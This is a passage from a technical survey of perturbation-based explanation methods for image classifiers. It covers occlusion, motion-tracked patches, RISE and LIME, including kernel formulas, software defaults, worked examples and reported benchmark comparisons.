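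Another remedy is to adapt the patches to the image. Valois and colleagues choose positions at random, but favour places where the class score has a large gradient, and discard patches that overlap too much. In their tests, 256 patches were enough for good performance. But their method runs the classifier on 32 altered versions of the image for each patch, so 256 patches still take about 8,200 runs. It also needs access to the network's gradients and internal features, so it is not a black-box method.

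Valois and colleagues' comparison of their method with an ordinary sliding patch is hard to interpret because they report the sliding patch's size inconsistently. They state in the main results that both methods used the same patch size, and the new method used 64 pixels, but the appendix lists 32 pixels for the sliding patch. The appendix also lists a stride of 1 and about 9,216 positions, only about a quarter of the number that a 32-pixel patch needs at that stride. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from better placement and how much from patch size.

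In video, an object can move out from under a fixed patch. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, make the patch follow the motion. They space starting points evenly over the first frame, put a patch around each one and move it from frame to frame using optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves. The patch's path forms a tube through the video. They then hide each tube together with the three that move most like it, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the tubes' lists of displacements. This can cover a whole person even if each patch covers only an arm or a leg.

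The tests of the method used three collections of short videos of human actions. Each score below is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Videos and network | Fixed patch | Moving patch | Moving patches merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCF101, R3D | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| UCF101, R(2+1)D | 0.419 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.282 |
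| Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Kinetics-400, TimeSformer | 0.003 | 0.055 | 0.069 |

Merging the patches added little in most rows. Most of the improvement came with the switch from a fixed to a moving patch, but the moving patches also differed in duration and, on Kinetics-700, in size. The fixed patch covered only half the frames, while a moving patch remained until the end of the video unless it left the picture. On Kinetics-700, the moving patches took up about 0.5% of the frame, compared with 2% for the fixed ones. Merging by movement also doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence in general, because two people who move differently may still end up in separate groups.

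The spacing of the starting points has the same role as the stride. When Uchiyama and colleagues halved the spacing from 8 to 4 pixels, the number of points rose from 196 to 784 and the average time per map rose from 0.73 to 2.55 seconds. They compared the two spacings only for speed.

### RISE: averaging over random coarse masks

RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, each hiding about half of it. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask as follows.

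1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid by interpolation until each cell is 32 pixels wide, so that visible areas fade gradually into hidden ones.
3. Shift the enlarged grid by a random distance in both directions and cut out a piece the size of the image.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, which turns hidden areas to zero, and record the class score.

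If $m^{(i)}$ is mask number $i$, with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), the value of pixel $j$ after $N$ masks is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_j]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot m^{(i)})\, m_j^{(i)}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[m_j]$ is the average visibility of the pixel, here one half. The result estimates the average class score of the perturbed images in which the pixel is visible.

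RISE can detect both dogs. Suppose each dog fills one cell and the class score is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 whenever a given dog is visible, so each dog gets a value of 1. A piece of grass has no effect on the score, and both dogs are hidden in a quarter of the masks, so the grass gets 0.75. Both dogs stand out from the grass, but by less than a single dog would if the score depended on it alone (1 compared with 0.5 for the grass). Since irrelevant regions don't get a value of zero, only the differences within a RISE map are informative.

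The masks use a coarse grid because hiding pixels independently would give far too many possible masks, and because slight changes scattered over individual pixels can alter a classifier's score sharply. But the grid also limits the map's detail, much as a patch does, because neighbouring pixels are usually visible or hidden together. The random shifts make the map smoother without removing this limit.

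RISE also has a source of noise that a sliding patch doesn't have, because its map depends on a random draw of masks. The formula divides by a pixel's expected visibility, not its actual visibility in the sample, so a pixel that was visible more often by chance gets a slightly higher value. Halving the random error takes about four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still report some noisy maps, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

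RISE has been compared with a sliding patch of 64 × 64 pixels and a stride of 8 pixels on the ImageNet validation photographs.

| Network and method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| ResNet50, RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG16, sliding patch | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did better on both measures for both networks, and the standard deviation of its scores over three runs was below 0.003. But the sliding patch needed only 441 positions, so RISE ran ResNet50 about 18 times as often and VGG16 about nine times as often. The patch was also 64 pixels wide, twice the width of a RISE cell, and the extra blur may explain part of its worse results. A test with several patch sizes could have measured this effect.

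## How LIME fits a local model over superpixels

Like RISE, LIME hides many random combinations of regions, each covering about half of the image. But its regions are superpixels, whose outlines follow the colours in the image. LIME then fits a surrogate model to the class scores, with one coefficient per superpixel, whereas RISE averages the scores.

### The procedure step by step

With its default settings, the official LIME code explains an image as follows.

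1. Divide the image into superpixels with a segmentation algorithm called quickshift.
2. Toss a fair coin for each superpixel and write down 1 for "visible" or 0 for "hidden". The resulting list is the on/off vector $z$.
3. Copy the image and fill every superpixel that has a 0 with that superpixel's mean colour.
4. Run the classifier on this perturbed image and store the probabilities of all classes.
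5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 images. The first is always the original, with a 1 for every superpixel.
6. Give each image a weight, which is higher the more superpixels are visible.
7. Fit a linear model that predicts the class score from the on/off vector, so that errors on images with a high weight count for more.
8. Highlight the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

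According to *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), LIME fits its linear surrogate model to the on/off vectors and not directly to the image. Each superpixel is therefore a single binary input to the surrogate, whether it covers an eye or half the sky.

The number of superpixels depends on the image. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) uses images divided into roughly 100 superpixels each.

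A computer that classifies 100 images a second needs ten seconds for the 1,000 runs. The runs don't have to be repeated for each class, because the code stores the probabilities of all the classes. By default, it fits a separate linear model for each of the five most probable classes.

### The objective, the loss and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an image $x$ as the solution of a minimisation problem:

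$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \left[ \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(g) \right]$$

$G$ is a family of models that a person can read, such as linear models or decision trees, and $g$ is one member of it. The function $f$ gives the classifier's probability for the chosen class. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, using a weight for each perturbed image. $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by the depth of a tree. The explanation $\hat{g}$ is the model in $G$ that minimizes the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega$. Adding parts to a model usually improves its fit, which lowers $\mathcal{L}$, but makes it harder to read, which raises $\Omega$.

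For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and a weighted squared loss. With $N$ perturbed images, where $x^{(i)}$ is image number $i$, $z^{(i)}$ its on/off vector and $\pi_i$ its weight, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i \left( f(x^{(i)}) - g(z^{(i)}) \right)^2, \qquad g(z) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j z_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of superpixels, $b_j$ the coefficient of superpixel $j$ and $b_0$ the constant. (The constant belongs to the software. The formula in the 2016 paper has none.) The weights come from an exponential kernel:

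$$\pi_i = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x, x^{(i)})^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

$D$ is a distance between the original and the perturbed image, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The original image has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. At a distance of $\sigma$ the weight is 0.37, and at $2\sigma$ it is 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity term $\Omega$ to zero if at most $K$ coefficients are nonzero, and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best model under this limit would mean trying every set of $K$ superpixels, and with 50 superpixels and $K = 10$ there are about ten billion sets. They therefore use an approximation that they call K-Lasso.

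Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which forces many of them to exactly zero. With a very strong penalty, all the coefficients are zero. As the penalty weakens, superpixels enter the model, and K-Lasso uses this sequence to pick $K$ of them. It then refits those $K$ by ordinary least squares, because the Lasso penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

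### The 2016 paper and the standard software

The software for images came after the paper. In a blog post in the code repository, the developers said they were still working on image explanations, and a list of plans describes the few minutes that the paper's explanations took as "too slow". The paper reports around ten minutes for each prediction of the Inception network. The paper's version and the software differ at nearly every step.

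| Step | 2016 paper | Default in the official code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Number of hidden superpixels | Drawn at random, with all numbers equally likely | About half, from one coin toss per superpixel |
| Fill | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |
| Distance | L2 distance for images | Cosine distance between the on/off vectors |
| Kernel width | No value stated for images | 0.25 |
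| Perturbed images | No number stated for the image example | 1,000, including the original |
| Fit | Lasso selects $K$ superpixels, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Display | Superpixels with positive coefficients, from a model with $K = 10$ | Five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients |

Ridge regression adds $\lambda \sum_j b_j^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. This pulls every coefficient towards zero without making any exactly zero. The code uses Lasso to select superpixels only if the user asks for it. By default, it keeps the 100,000 superpixels with the largest coefficients, which means it keeps them all, since no ordinary segmentation produces that many. If the user asks for six or fewer, the code switches to forward selection, which adds superpixels one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit.

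The documentation for these settings is unreliable. A comment in the code describes the default fill as the mean colour of the image, but the code computes a separate mean for each superpixel. The online LIME documentation has only "TODO" for the fill setting. Its description of the image explainer also describes sampling numerical features from a normal distribution, which the image code doesn't do.

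The choice of fill matters more for superpixels than for square patches, because a superpixel contains similar colours by design. If a superpixel is a smooth piece of sky, filling it with its mean colour changes almost nothing, so the superpixel's coefficient is close to zero even if the classifier relies on the sky. Garreau and Mardaoui make the same point from their formulas. Grey fill would remove the blue, but it would also add a grey shape to the picture.

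### How local the fit is

L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Between two images, it depends on which pixels changed and by how much, so hiding a large, bright superpixel takes an image further from the original than hiding a small, grey one. The cosine distance in the software ignores both size and colour. If $v$ of the $d$ superpixels are visible, it equals

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{v/d}$$

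so the weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out. The code also takes the square root of the exponential, which puts a 2 in the formula:

$$\pi = \exp\left( -\frac{(1 - \sqrt{v/d})^2}{2\nu^2} \right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

In the paper's notation this corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.35$. The weights fall slowly at first.

| Share of superpixels hidden | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
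| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of the image | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, so it almost never samples images close to the original, even though the kernel gives those images the most weight. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the perturbed images have between 40 and 60 hidden, and their weights range from 0.67 at 40 to 0.34 at 60. The chance that an image has 20 or fewer hidden is below one in a billion. Apart from the original, the fit therefore describes how the classifier responds to images with about half their superpixels hidden.

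The sampling in the paper is different. If every number of hidden superpixels is equally likely, about a fifth of the images have no more than 20 hidden, so there are images near the original for the kernel to give more weight to. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists locality as one of five known problems, because an explanation may not be specific to the image if the perturbed images don't represent the classifier's behaviour near it.

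A smaller kernel width doesn't solve this problem as long as the sampling stays the same. With a width of 0.05, an image with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of about 0.00000004. *GLIME* (2023) shows that nearly all the weight then falls on the original image, and the ridge penalty dominates the fit. One image isn't enough to estimate what any superpixel contributes, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

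### Other packages and other descriptions

LIME's default settings differ between software packages. Xplique uses 150 perturbed images, Euclidean (L2) distance, a kernel width of 45 and a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 2$. With 100 superpixels, the local model estimates 101 coefficients, including the intercept, from 150 measurements.

Another explanation library, DIANNA, calls the official code in its *Source code for lime_image* but sets the kernel width to 25 and the number of images to 5,000. At that width the kernel has almost no effect, because cosine distance is never above 1 here and even a completely hidden image has a weight above 0.999.

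Published accounts also disagree about the distance used in the kernel. Knab and colleagues give the standard kernel with the L2 distance between on/off vectors, which is the square root of the number of hidden superpixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) lists as the default a kernel that uses the number itself. With either distance and the software's width of 0.25, the paper's kernel would give an image with one hidden superpixel a weight of 0.0000001. The official code gives such an image a weight of 0.9998 if it has 100 superpixels.

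*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes grey fill, L2 distance and Lasso, and lists 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples as the defaults. In the official code, however, quickshift determines the number of superpixels. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) lists mean colour and ridge regression as the defaults, which matches the code, but it uses 1 for hidden superpixels, while the code uses 1 for visible ones. Fitting the model to vectors coded that way would reverse the sign of every coefficient. If a study reports only that it used LIME with defaults, readers can't tell what most of these settings were.

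### A worked example with three superpixels

Suppose an image has three superpixels, a dog's face, its ear and some grass, and the class score for "dog" is

$$f(z) = 0.1 + 0.6\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_1 z_2$$

where $z_1$ stands for the face, $z_2$ for the ear and $z_3$ for the grass. The face adds 0.6 to the score. The ear adds 0.2, but only if the face is visible, and the grass has no effect. With three superpixels there are only eight on/off patterns, so a computer can try them all. If every pattern has the same weight and there is no ridge penalty, the best linear model is

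$$g(z) = 0.05 + 0.7\,z_1 + 0.1\,z_2 + 0\,z_3$$

| Face | Ear | Grass | Class score | Linear model | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

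When all patterns are present and equally weighted, each coefficient is the average score with the superpixel visible minus the average score with it hidden. The next table adds results for the software's kernel, again without the ridge penalty, and for hiding one superpixel at a time.

| Superpixel | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | Coefficient, equal weights | Coefficient, default kernel | Drop when hidden alone |
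| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ear | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

RISE would estimate the averages in the column for visible superpixels if it used these three regions. The grass gets 0.45 in that column, although it is irrelevant. Subtracting the average for hidden superpixels brings the grass to zero, which makes LIME's numbers easier to read than RISE's.

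LIME and occlusion differ in how they treat the 0.2 that needs both the face and the ear. Occlusion hides one superpixel at a time and assigns the full 0.2 to each, so the drops add up to 1.0, although hiding everything lowers the score by only 0.8. The fit with equal weights assigns half of the 0.2 to each, because each superpixel adds it only when the other is visible, which happens in half of the patterns. The default kernel assigns each an amount between these two, since it gives more weight to patterns with more superpixels visible. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that, in general, LIME without a ridge penalty approaches hiding one region at a time as the kernel becomes very narrow, and the fit with equal weights as it becomes very wide.

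The ridge penalty has a large effect on a fit to only eight images. With equal weights, it would shrink the coefficients by a third, to 0.47 for the face and 0.07 for the ear. With 1,000 images it shrinks them by less than one per cent, which is why Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of their analysis.

$R^2$, a common measure of how well a linear model fits, is the share of the variation in the scores that the model reproduces. In the example, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared deviations of the scores from their mean add up to 1.02, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.02/1.02 \approx 0.98$. The fit is nearly perfect, but the coefficients don't show that the ear does not raise the score without the face. A reader would wrongly conclude that showing the ear alone raises the score by 0.1.

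### From coefficients to a highlighted picture

By default, the official code returns the image with a mask over the five superpixels that have the largest positive coefficients. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.5 therefore looks the same as one with 0.01. Because the model is fitted to a random sample, irrelevant superpixels don't get coefficients of exactly zero, and about half of them end up slightly positive. An image with one decisive superpixel and 99 irrelevant ones will usually still show five highlighted regions. Colouring the superpixels by the size of their coefficients would avoid this problem.

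Ribeiro and colleagues displayed their three explanations of the photograph with the dog and the guitar in a similar way. With $K = 10$, they kept the superpixels with positive coefficients and greyed out the rest. They describe the regions as "quite natural to humans", and argue that seeing the wrong answer, "electric guitar", attributed to the fretboard should increase trust in the network.

That argument rests on plausibility. The explanation may well be faithful too, but people finding the regions natural doesn't establish that. A direct test is to have the network classify the greyed-out picture, which is itself a perturbed image. If the highlighted regions carry the evidence for "electric guitar", the network should still give that class a fairly high probability when it sees only those regions. Hiding only the fretboard should lower the probability.

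Showing only positive coefficients also hides the competition between classes. Because the class probabilities sum to 1, each superpixel's coefficients sum to zero across all classes under the software's default settings. A region that supports "electric guitar" must therefore count against at least one other class, perhaps "Labrador". Users can turn off the positive-only default to show negative regions in a second colour.

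### What a sum over regions cannot express

One of two limits that Ribeiro and colleagues name is that superpixels cannot explain some predictions. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible and hidden regions can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Hiding a few superpixels leaves the others brown, and with the software's mean-colour fill the hidden ones stay brown too, so the score might hardly change and all the coefficients would be close to zero. The user would need a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the image has its original colours or neutral ones.

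There may also be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. In the example of two dogs side by side, the fitted sum for the original image (½ for each dog plus the constant ¼) predicts a score of 1.25, which is impossible for a probability, and the fit's $R^2$ is only 0.67.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how faithful the surrogate model is on the perturbed images and showing the result to the user. The official code computes a weighted $R^2$ for each class and the surrogate's prediction for the original image, but the highlighted picture shows neither number. They also suggest using the measurement to choose between families of surrogate models, but leave this to future work. A decision tree would suit the example with the face and the ear. It would split on whether the face is visible and, if so, on whether the ear is, which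 would reproduce all eight scores exactly.

A high $R^2$ can be misleading because the code computes it on the same images it used for the fit. If the class scores were pure noise, unrelated to which superpixels are visible, an unpenalized linear model with 100 superpixels would still reach an average $R^2$ of about 0.67 on 150 equally weighted images, and about 0.10 on 1,000. Testing the surrogate on a new set of perturbed images would remove this bias, but would require more classifier runs.

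## What mathematical analysis shows about the two methods

LIME's coefficients depend on which perturbed images the program randomly draws, but they vary less as the sample grows. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients approach fixed values and derived a formula for calculating them. One can apply the formula to a simple classifier and compare the result with occlusion.

### How the coefficients settle as the sample grows

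The theorem applies to any classifier with bounded scores, as long as the fit has no ridge penalty. Suppose the class score is a probability, there are $d$ superpixels and the kernel width is $\nu$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total error a user will accept, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors of all coefficients, and let $\eta$ be the accepted chance of a larger error. A sufficient number of perturbed images is then

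$$N \ge \frac{2^{21}\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

Halving the accepted error quadruples this number, as usual in random sampling. Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies it by at least 128.

For 100 superpixels, the default width of 0.25, a total error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about $10^{51}$ images, while LIME draws 1,000 by default. So although the theorem proves that the limit exists, it can't show that an ordinary run comes close to it. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their control of the error is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow.

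Part of the reason is that the proof cautiously allows for every image having a weight as low as that of an image with all superpixels hidden. That weight is 0.0003 at the default width, while a typical perturbed image has a weight of about 0.5. Allowing for such low weights produces the exponential factor, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ here. Without this factor, the formula would still give about $10^{23}$ images.

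Ordinary regression theory gives a much lower estimate of the error. If the surrogate model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a coefficient fitted to 1,000 images has a standard error of about $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.006$, and the total error for 100 superpixels is about 0.07. These figures are estimates, and repeated runs give a better measure of the actual variation.

### Adding classifiers and widening the kernel

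If a class score is the sum of two functions, its limit coefficients in LIME are the sums of the coefficients for each function. For example, the LIME explanation of an ensemble that averages two networks' probabilities is the average of the two networks' explanations, provided the superpixels, fill and kernel are the same. Occlusion has the same property because it subtracts one score from another.

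*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* puts this in a general form. If $v$ is the list of class scores for all $2^d$ combinations of visible and hidden regions, each method calculates its credits as

$$a = Av$$

where $A$ is a fixed table of numbers. In the table for occlusion, each row contains a single 1, for the original image, and a single −1, for the image without the region in question. The table for LIME depends on the kernel, the penalty and whether the fit has a constant.

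Additivity has limits in practice. Adding the logits of two networks does not add their probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. LIME also stops being additive if it selects superpixels with Lasso or forward selection, because the selection depends on the scores.

Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula for the limit is hard to interpret, because the weights affect every term. It becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all images have the same weight. Each superpixel is then visible in half of the images, independently of the others, so its coefficient is the covariance between the class score and its on/off value, divided by the variance of that value, which is ¼. If $E[f]$ is the mean score over all perturbed images and $E[f \mid z_j = 1]$ the mean over those that show superpixel $j$, this gives

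$$b_j = \frac{\tfrac12 E[f \mid z_j=1] - \tfrac12 E[f]}{\tfrac14} = 2\left(E[f \mid z_j=1] - E[f]\right)$$

In the earlier example with the dog's face, ear and grass, the mean score was 0.80 with the face visible and 0.45 overall. Twice the difference is 0.70, which matches the fitted coefficient. The difference is doubled because the overall mean lies halfway between the mean with the superpixel visible and the mean with it hidden.

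Covert and colleagues identify this quantity as the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It measures how much a player contributes on average to all possible groups of other players. Here the superpixels are the players, and each group's value is the class score.

### A detector that needs every part of a shape

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formulas on a classifier that detects a fixed shape in a greyscale image. If $S$ is the set of pixels in the shape and $\tau$ a brightness threshold between 0 and 1, the score is

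$$f(x) = \prod_{u \in S} \mathbf{1}[x_u > \tau]$$

This is 1 if every pixel of the shape is brighter than the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original image contains the shape, the fill is black and the shape extends over $p$ superpixels. Hiding any of them turns the score to 0. All $p$ are visible in $1/2^p$ of the perturbed images. Among the images that show one particular superpixel of the shape, the others are all visible in $1/2^{p-1}$. With a wide kernel, that superpixel's coefficient is therefore

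$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

and every superpixel outside the shape gets zero.

| Superpixels containing part of the shape | Share of perturbed images that show all of them | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

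LIME thus picks out the right superpixels, but the size of their coefficients depends on how many superpixels the segmentation divides the shape into. For the same classifier and image, if one segmentation puts the shape into a single superpixel and another divides it into five, the coefficient of each of the five is one-sixteenth as large. The coefficients don't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains, so even if only a single pixel of the shape falls into a neighbouring superpixel, both superpixels get a coefficient of ½.

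For the case in the last row of the table, a sample of 1,000 images would contain only about one perturbed image, apart from the original, in which the whole shape is visible. An ordinary LIME run would provide almost no evidence for estimating the coefficients.

The Banzhaf value has a property that Covert and colleagues call 2-efficiency, meaning that if two players merge into one, the new player's value is the sum of their old values. So when a superpixel is cut in two, the coefficients of the pieces add up to that of the whole, as long as the fill stays the same. But the cut also affects other superpixels. If a shape covers four superpixels, each has a coefficient of 1/8. Cutting one of them through the shape gives its two pieces 1/16 each, and the three uncut superpixels also fall to 1/16.

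Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula by running LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with black fill, the default penalty and 1,000 images per run. The fitted coefficients were close to the predicted ones, and each superpixel containing part of the shape had a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$.

If a superpixel's fill is brighter than the threshold, hiding that superpixel doesn't turn off the detector. With a wide kernel, the superpixel's coefficient is then zero, even if part of the shape runs through it. This can happen with the software's default fill, which is the superpixel's mean colour, when the superpixel is bright.

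### Linear classifiers and regions that resemble their fill

A linear classifier multiplies the value $x_u$ of each pixel by a fixed number $\lambda_u$ and adds the results. If $r_u$ is the fill at that pixel and $J_j$ the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, the limit coefficient is

$$b_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - r_u)$$

For linear classifiers, LIME and occlusion give identical results if they use the same regions and fill. LIME's coefficient for superpixel $j$ equals the drop in score from hiding that superpixel alone, regardless of the kernel width. The surrogate model also predicts the score of the original image exactly.

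The coefficient depends on the difference between the pixels and their fill. A region that looks like its fill gets a coefficient near zero, however large its $\lambda$ values are. For example, a superpixel might have four pixels with brightness 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier might multiply each by 0.1.

| Fill | Brightness of the fill | Coefficient of the superpixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
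| Black | 0 | 0.32 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Mean of the superpixel | 0.8 | 0 |
| White | 1 | −0.08 |

The classifier and the image are the same in every row, but the superpixel is evidence for the class with a black fill and evidence against it with a white one. Each result is correct relative to the fill used, since the region is brighter than black and darker than white. With the mean as fill, the coefficient is exactly zero for any superpixel whose $\lambda$ values are all equal, because differences from a mean add up to zero.

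Garreau and Mardaoui found the same effect on another handwritten digit, using a linear classifier whose $\lambda$ values increased towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that corner had high $\lambda$ values but contained only black pixels, so its LIME coefficient was zero when the fill was black.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of LIME for tables of numbers, also found that an important feature can vanish from the explanation of a linear model, in this case because LIME's parameters are poorly chosen. The surrogate also generally has some error even near the case it explains. For linear classifiers, the image version of LIME does better on both counts, but the fill can still make a region disappear from the explanation.

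### Two regions that interact

Linear classifiers have no interactions between regions, and interactions are where occlusion and LIME differ. With two regions, any class score has the form

$$f(z) = c + a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + k\, z_1 z_2$$

where $k$ is the part that appears only if both regions are visible. Hiding the first region alone lowers the score by $a_1 + k$, so that is its credit from occlusion. In LIME with a wide kernel, the second region is visible in only half of the images, so the first gets $a_1 + k/2$.

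If the classifier needs both regions, $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ and $k = 1$. If either region is enough, as with the two dogs side by side, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $k = -1$. The formulas then give the same credits as the earlier comparison. Occlusion gives each region 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while LIME gives each region ½ in both cases.

The same happens with more than two regions. If any one of $p$ regions is enough, the score is 1 whenever a given region is visible, and the overall mean is $1 - 1/2^p$. Twice the gap between these values is $1/2^{p-1}$, the same as for the shape detector, which needs all $p$ regions. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficients are therefore the same for a classifier that needs five features together and one that needs only one of the five. Occlusion distinguishes the two by giving each feature 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the 0 also makes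 the features look irrelevant.

A narrow kernel turns LIME into occlusion, at least for an ideal fit that includes every combination of regions and has no ridge penalty. As the width shrinks towards zero, an image with two hidden superpixels loses its weight much faster than an image with one. The fit then depends on just $d + 1$ images, the original and the $d$ images with a single superpixel hidden. The surrogate has $d + 1$ adjustable numbers, so it can match all of these scores exactly. With $u(D)$ for the original score and $u(D \setminus \{i\})$ for the score without superpixel $i$, that means

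$$b_0 + \sum_{j} b_j = u(D), \qquad b_0 + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j = u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $b_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, which is the credit superpixel $i$ gets from hiding one superpixel at a time. Covert and colleagues obtain the same result by giving these $d + 1$ images a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

When there are many superpixels, LIME's kernel has to be extremely narrow for the images with one superpixel hidden to far outweigh those with two hidden, because there are far more ways to hide two than one. With 100 superpixels, the kernel width has to be about 0.002, less than a hundredth of the default, for the images with one hidden to have 100 times the total weight of those with two hidden. *GLIME* showed that a real run at such a width would fail, because LIME's random sample contains almost no images with so few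 superpixels hidden.

The default width can produce either pattern, depending on how many superpixels the image has. The next table gives the coefficients for an ideal fit without a penalty. In the last column, the image has 98 other superpixels that the classifier ignores.

| Classifier | Occlusion | LIME, very wide kernel | LIME, default width, only these two superpixels | LIME, default width, 100 superpixels |
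| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both regions | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.51 and 0.51 |
| Either region is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.49 and 0.49 |

With only two superpixels, the image with both hidden has a weight of 0.0003, so it barely affects the fit, which matches the other three images. With 100 superpixels, nearly all the images have about half their superpixels hidden, so their weights are similar. Adding 98 irrelevant superpixels therefore halves the coefficients in the top row, although the classifier responds to the two regions as before.

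### How local LIME is at its default width

At the default kernel width, LIME gives an image with half its superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.50, compared with 1 for the original. The kernel also does little to favour the less altered images within the sample. For an image with 100 superpixels, the perturbed versions have 50 hidden on average, and the weights lower that average only to about 49. LIME's default explanation of such an image is close to the Banzhaf value, which uses no kernel. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also notes that LIME's default settings are close to limiting cases in which it reduces to other methods.

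LIME's explanation can miss how a classifier behaves on images close to the original. Suppose a classifier gives a dog image a score of 1 if the dog's face and at least 80 of the 100 superpixels are visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding only the face lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the face full credit. Almost none of LIME's random perturbed images have 80 superpixels visible, so the original is the only image in its sample with a score above 0, and all the coefficients are close to zero.

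A better kernel width is hard to choose. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that with a very wide kernel, a simple model has to imitate a complicated one everywhere, while a very narrow kernel leaves only copies of the original case, so the surrogate becomes a constant. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that, for tables of numbers, narrowing the kernel makes the surrogate fit more closely but also makes its coefficients vary more from run to run.

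Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe LIME, occlusion and six other methods as fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to the classifier in some neighbourhood of the input. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that no neighbourhood width suits every purpose. If a surrogate is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of that kind could achieve over all inputs.

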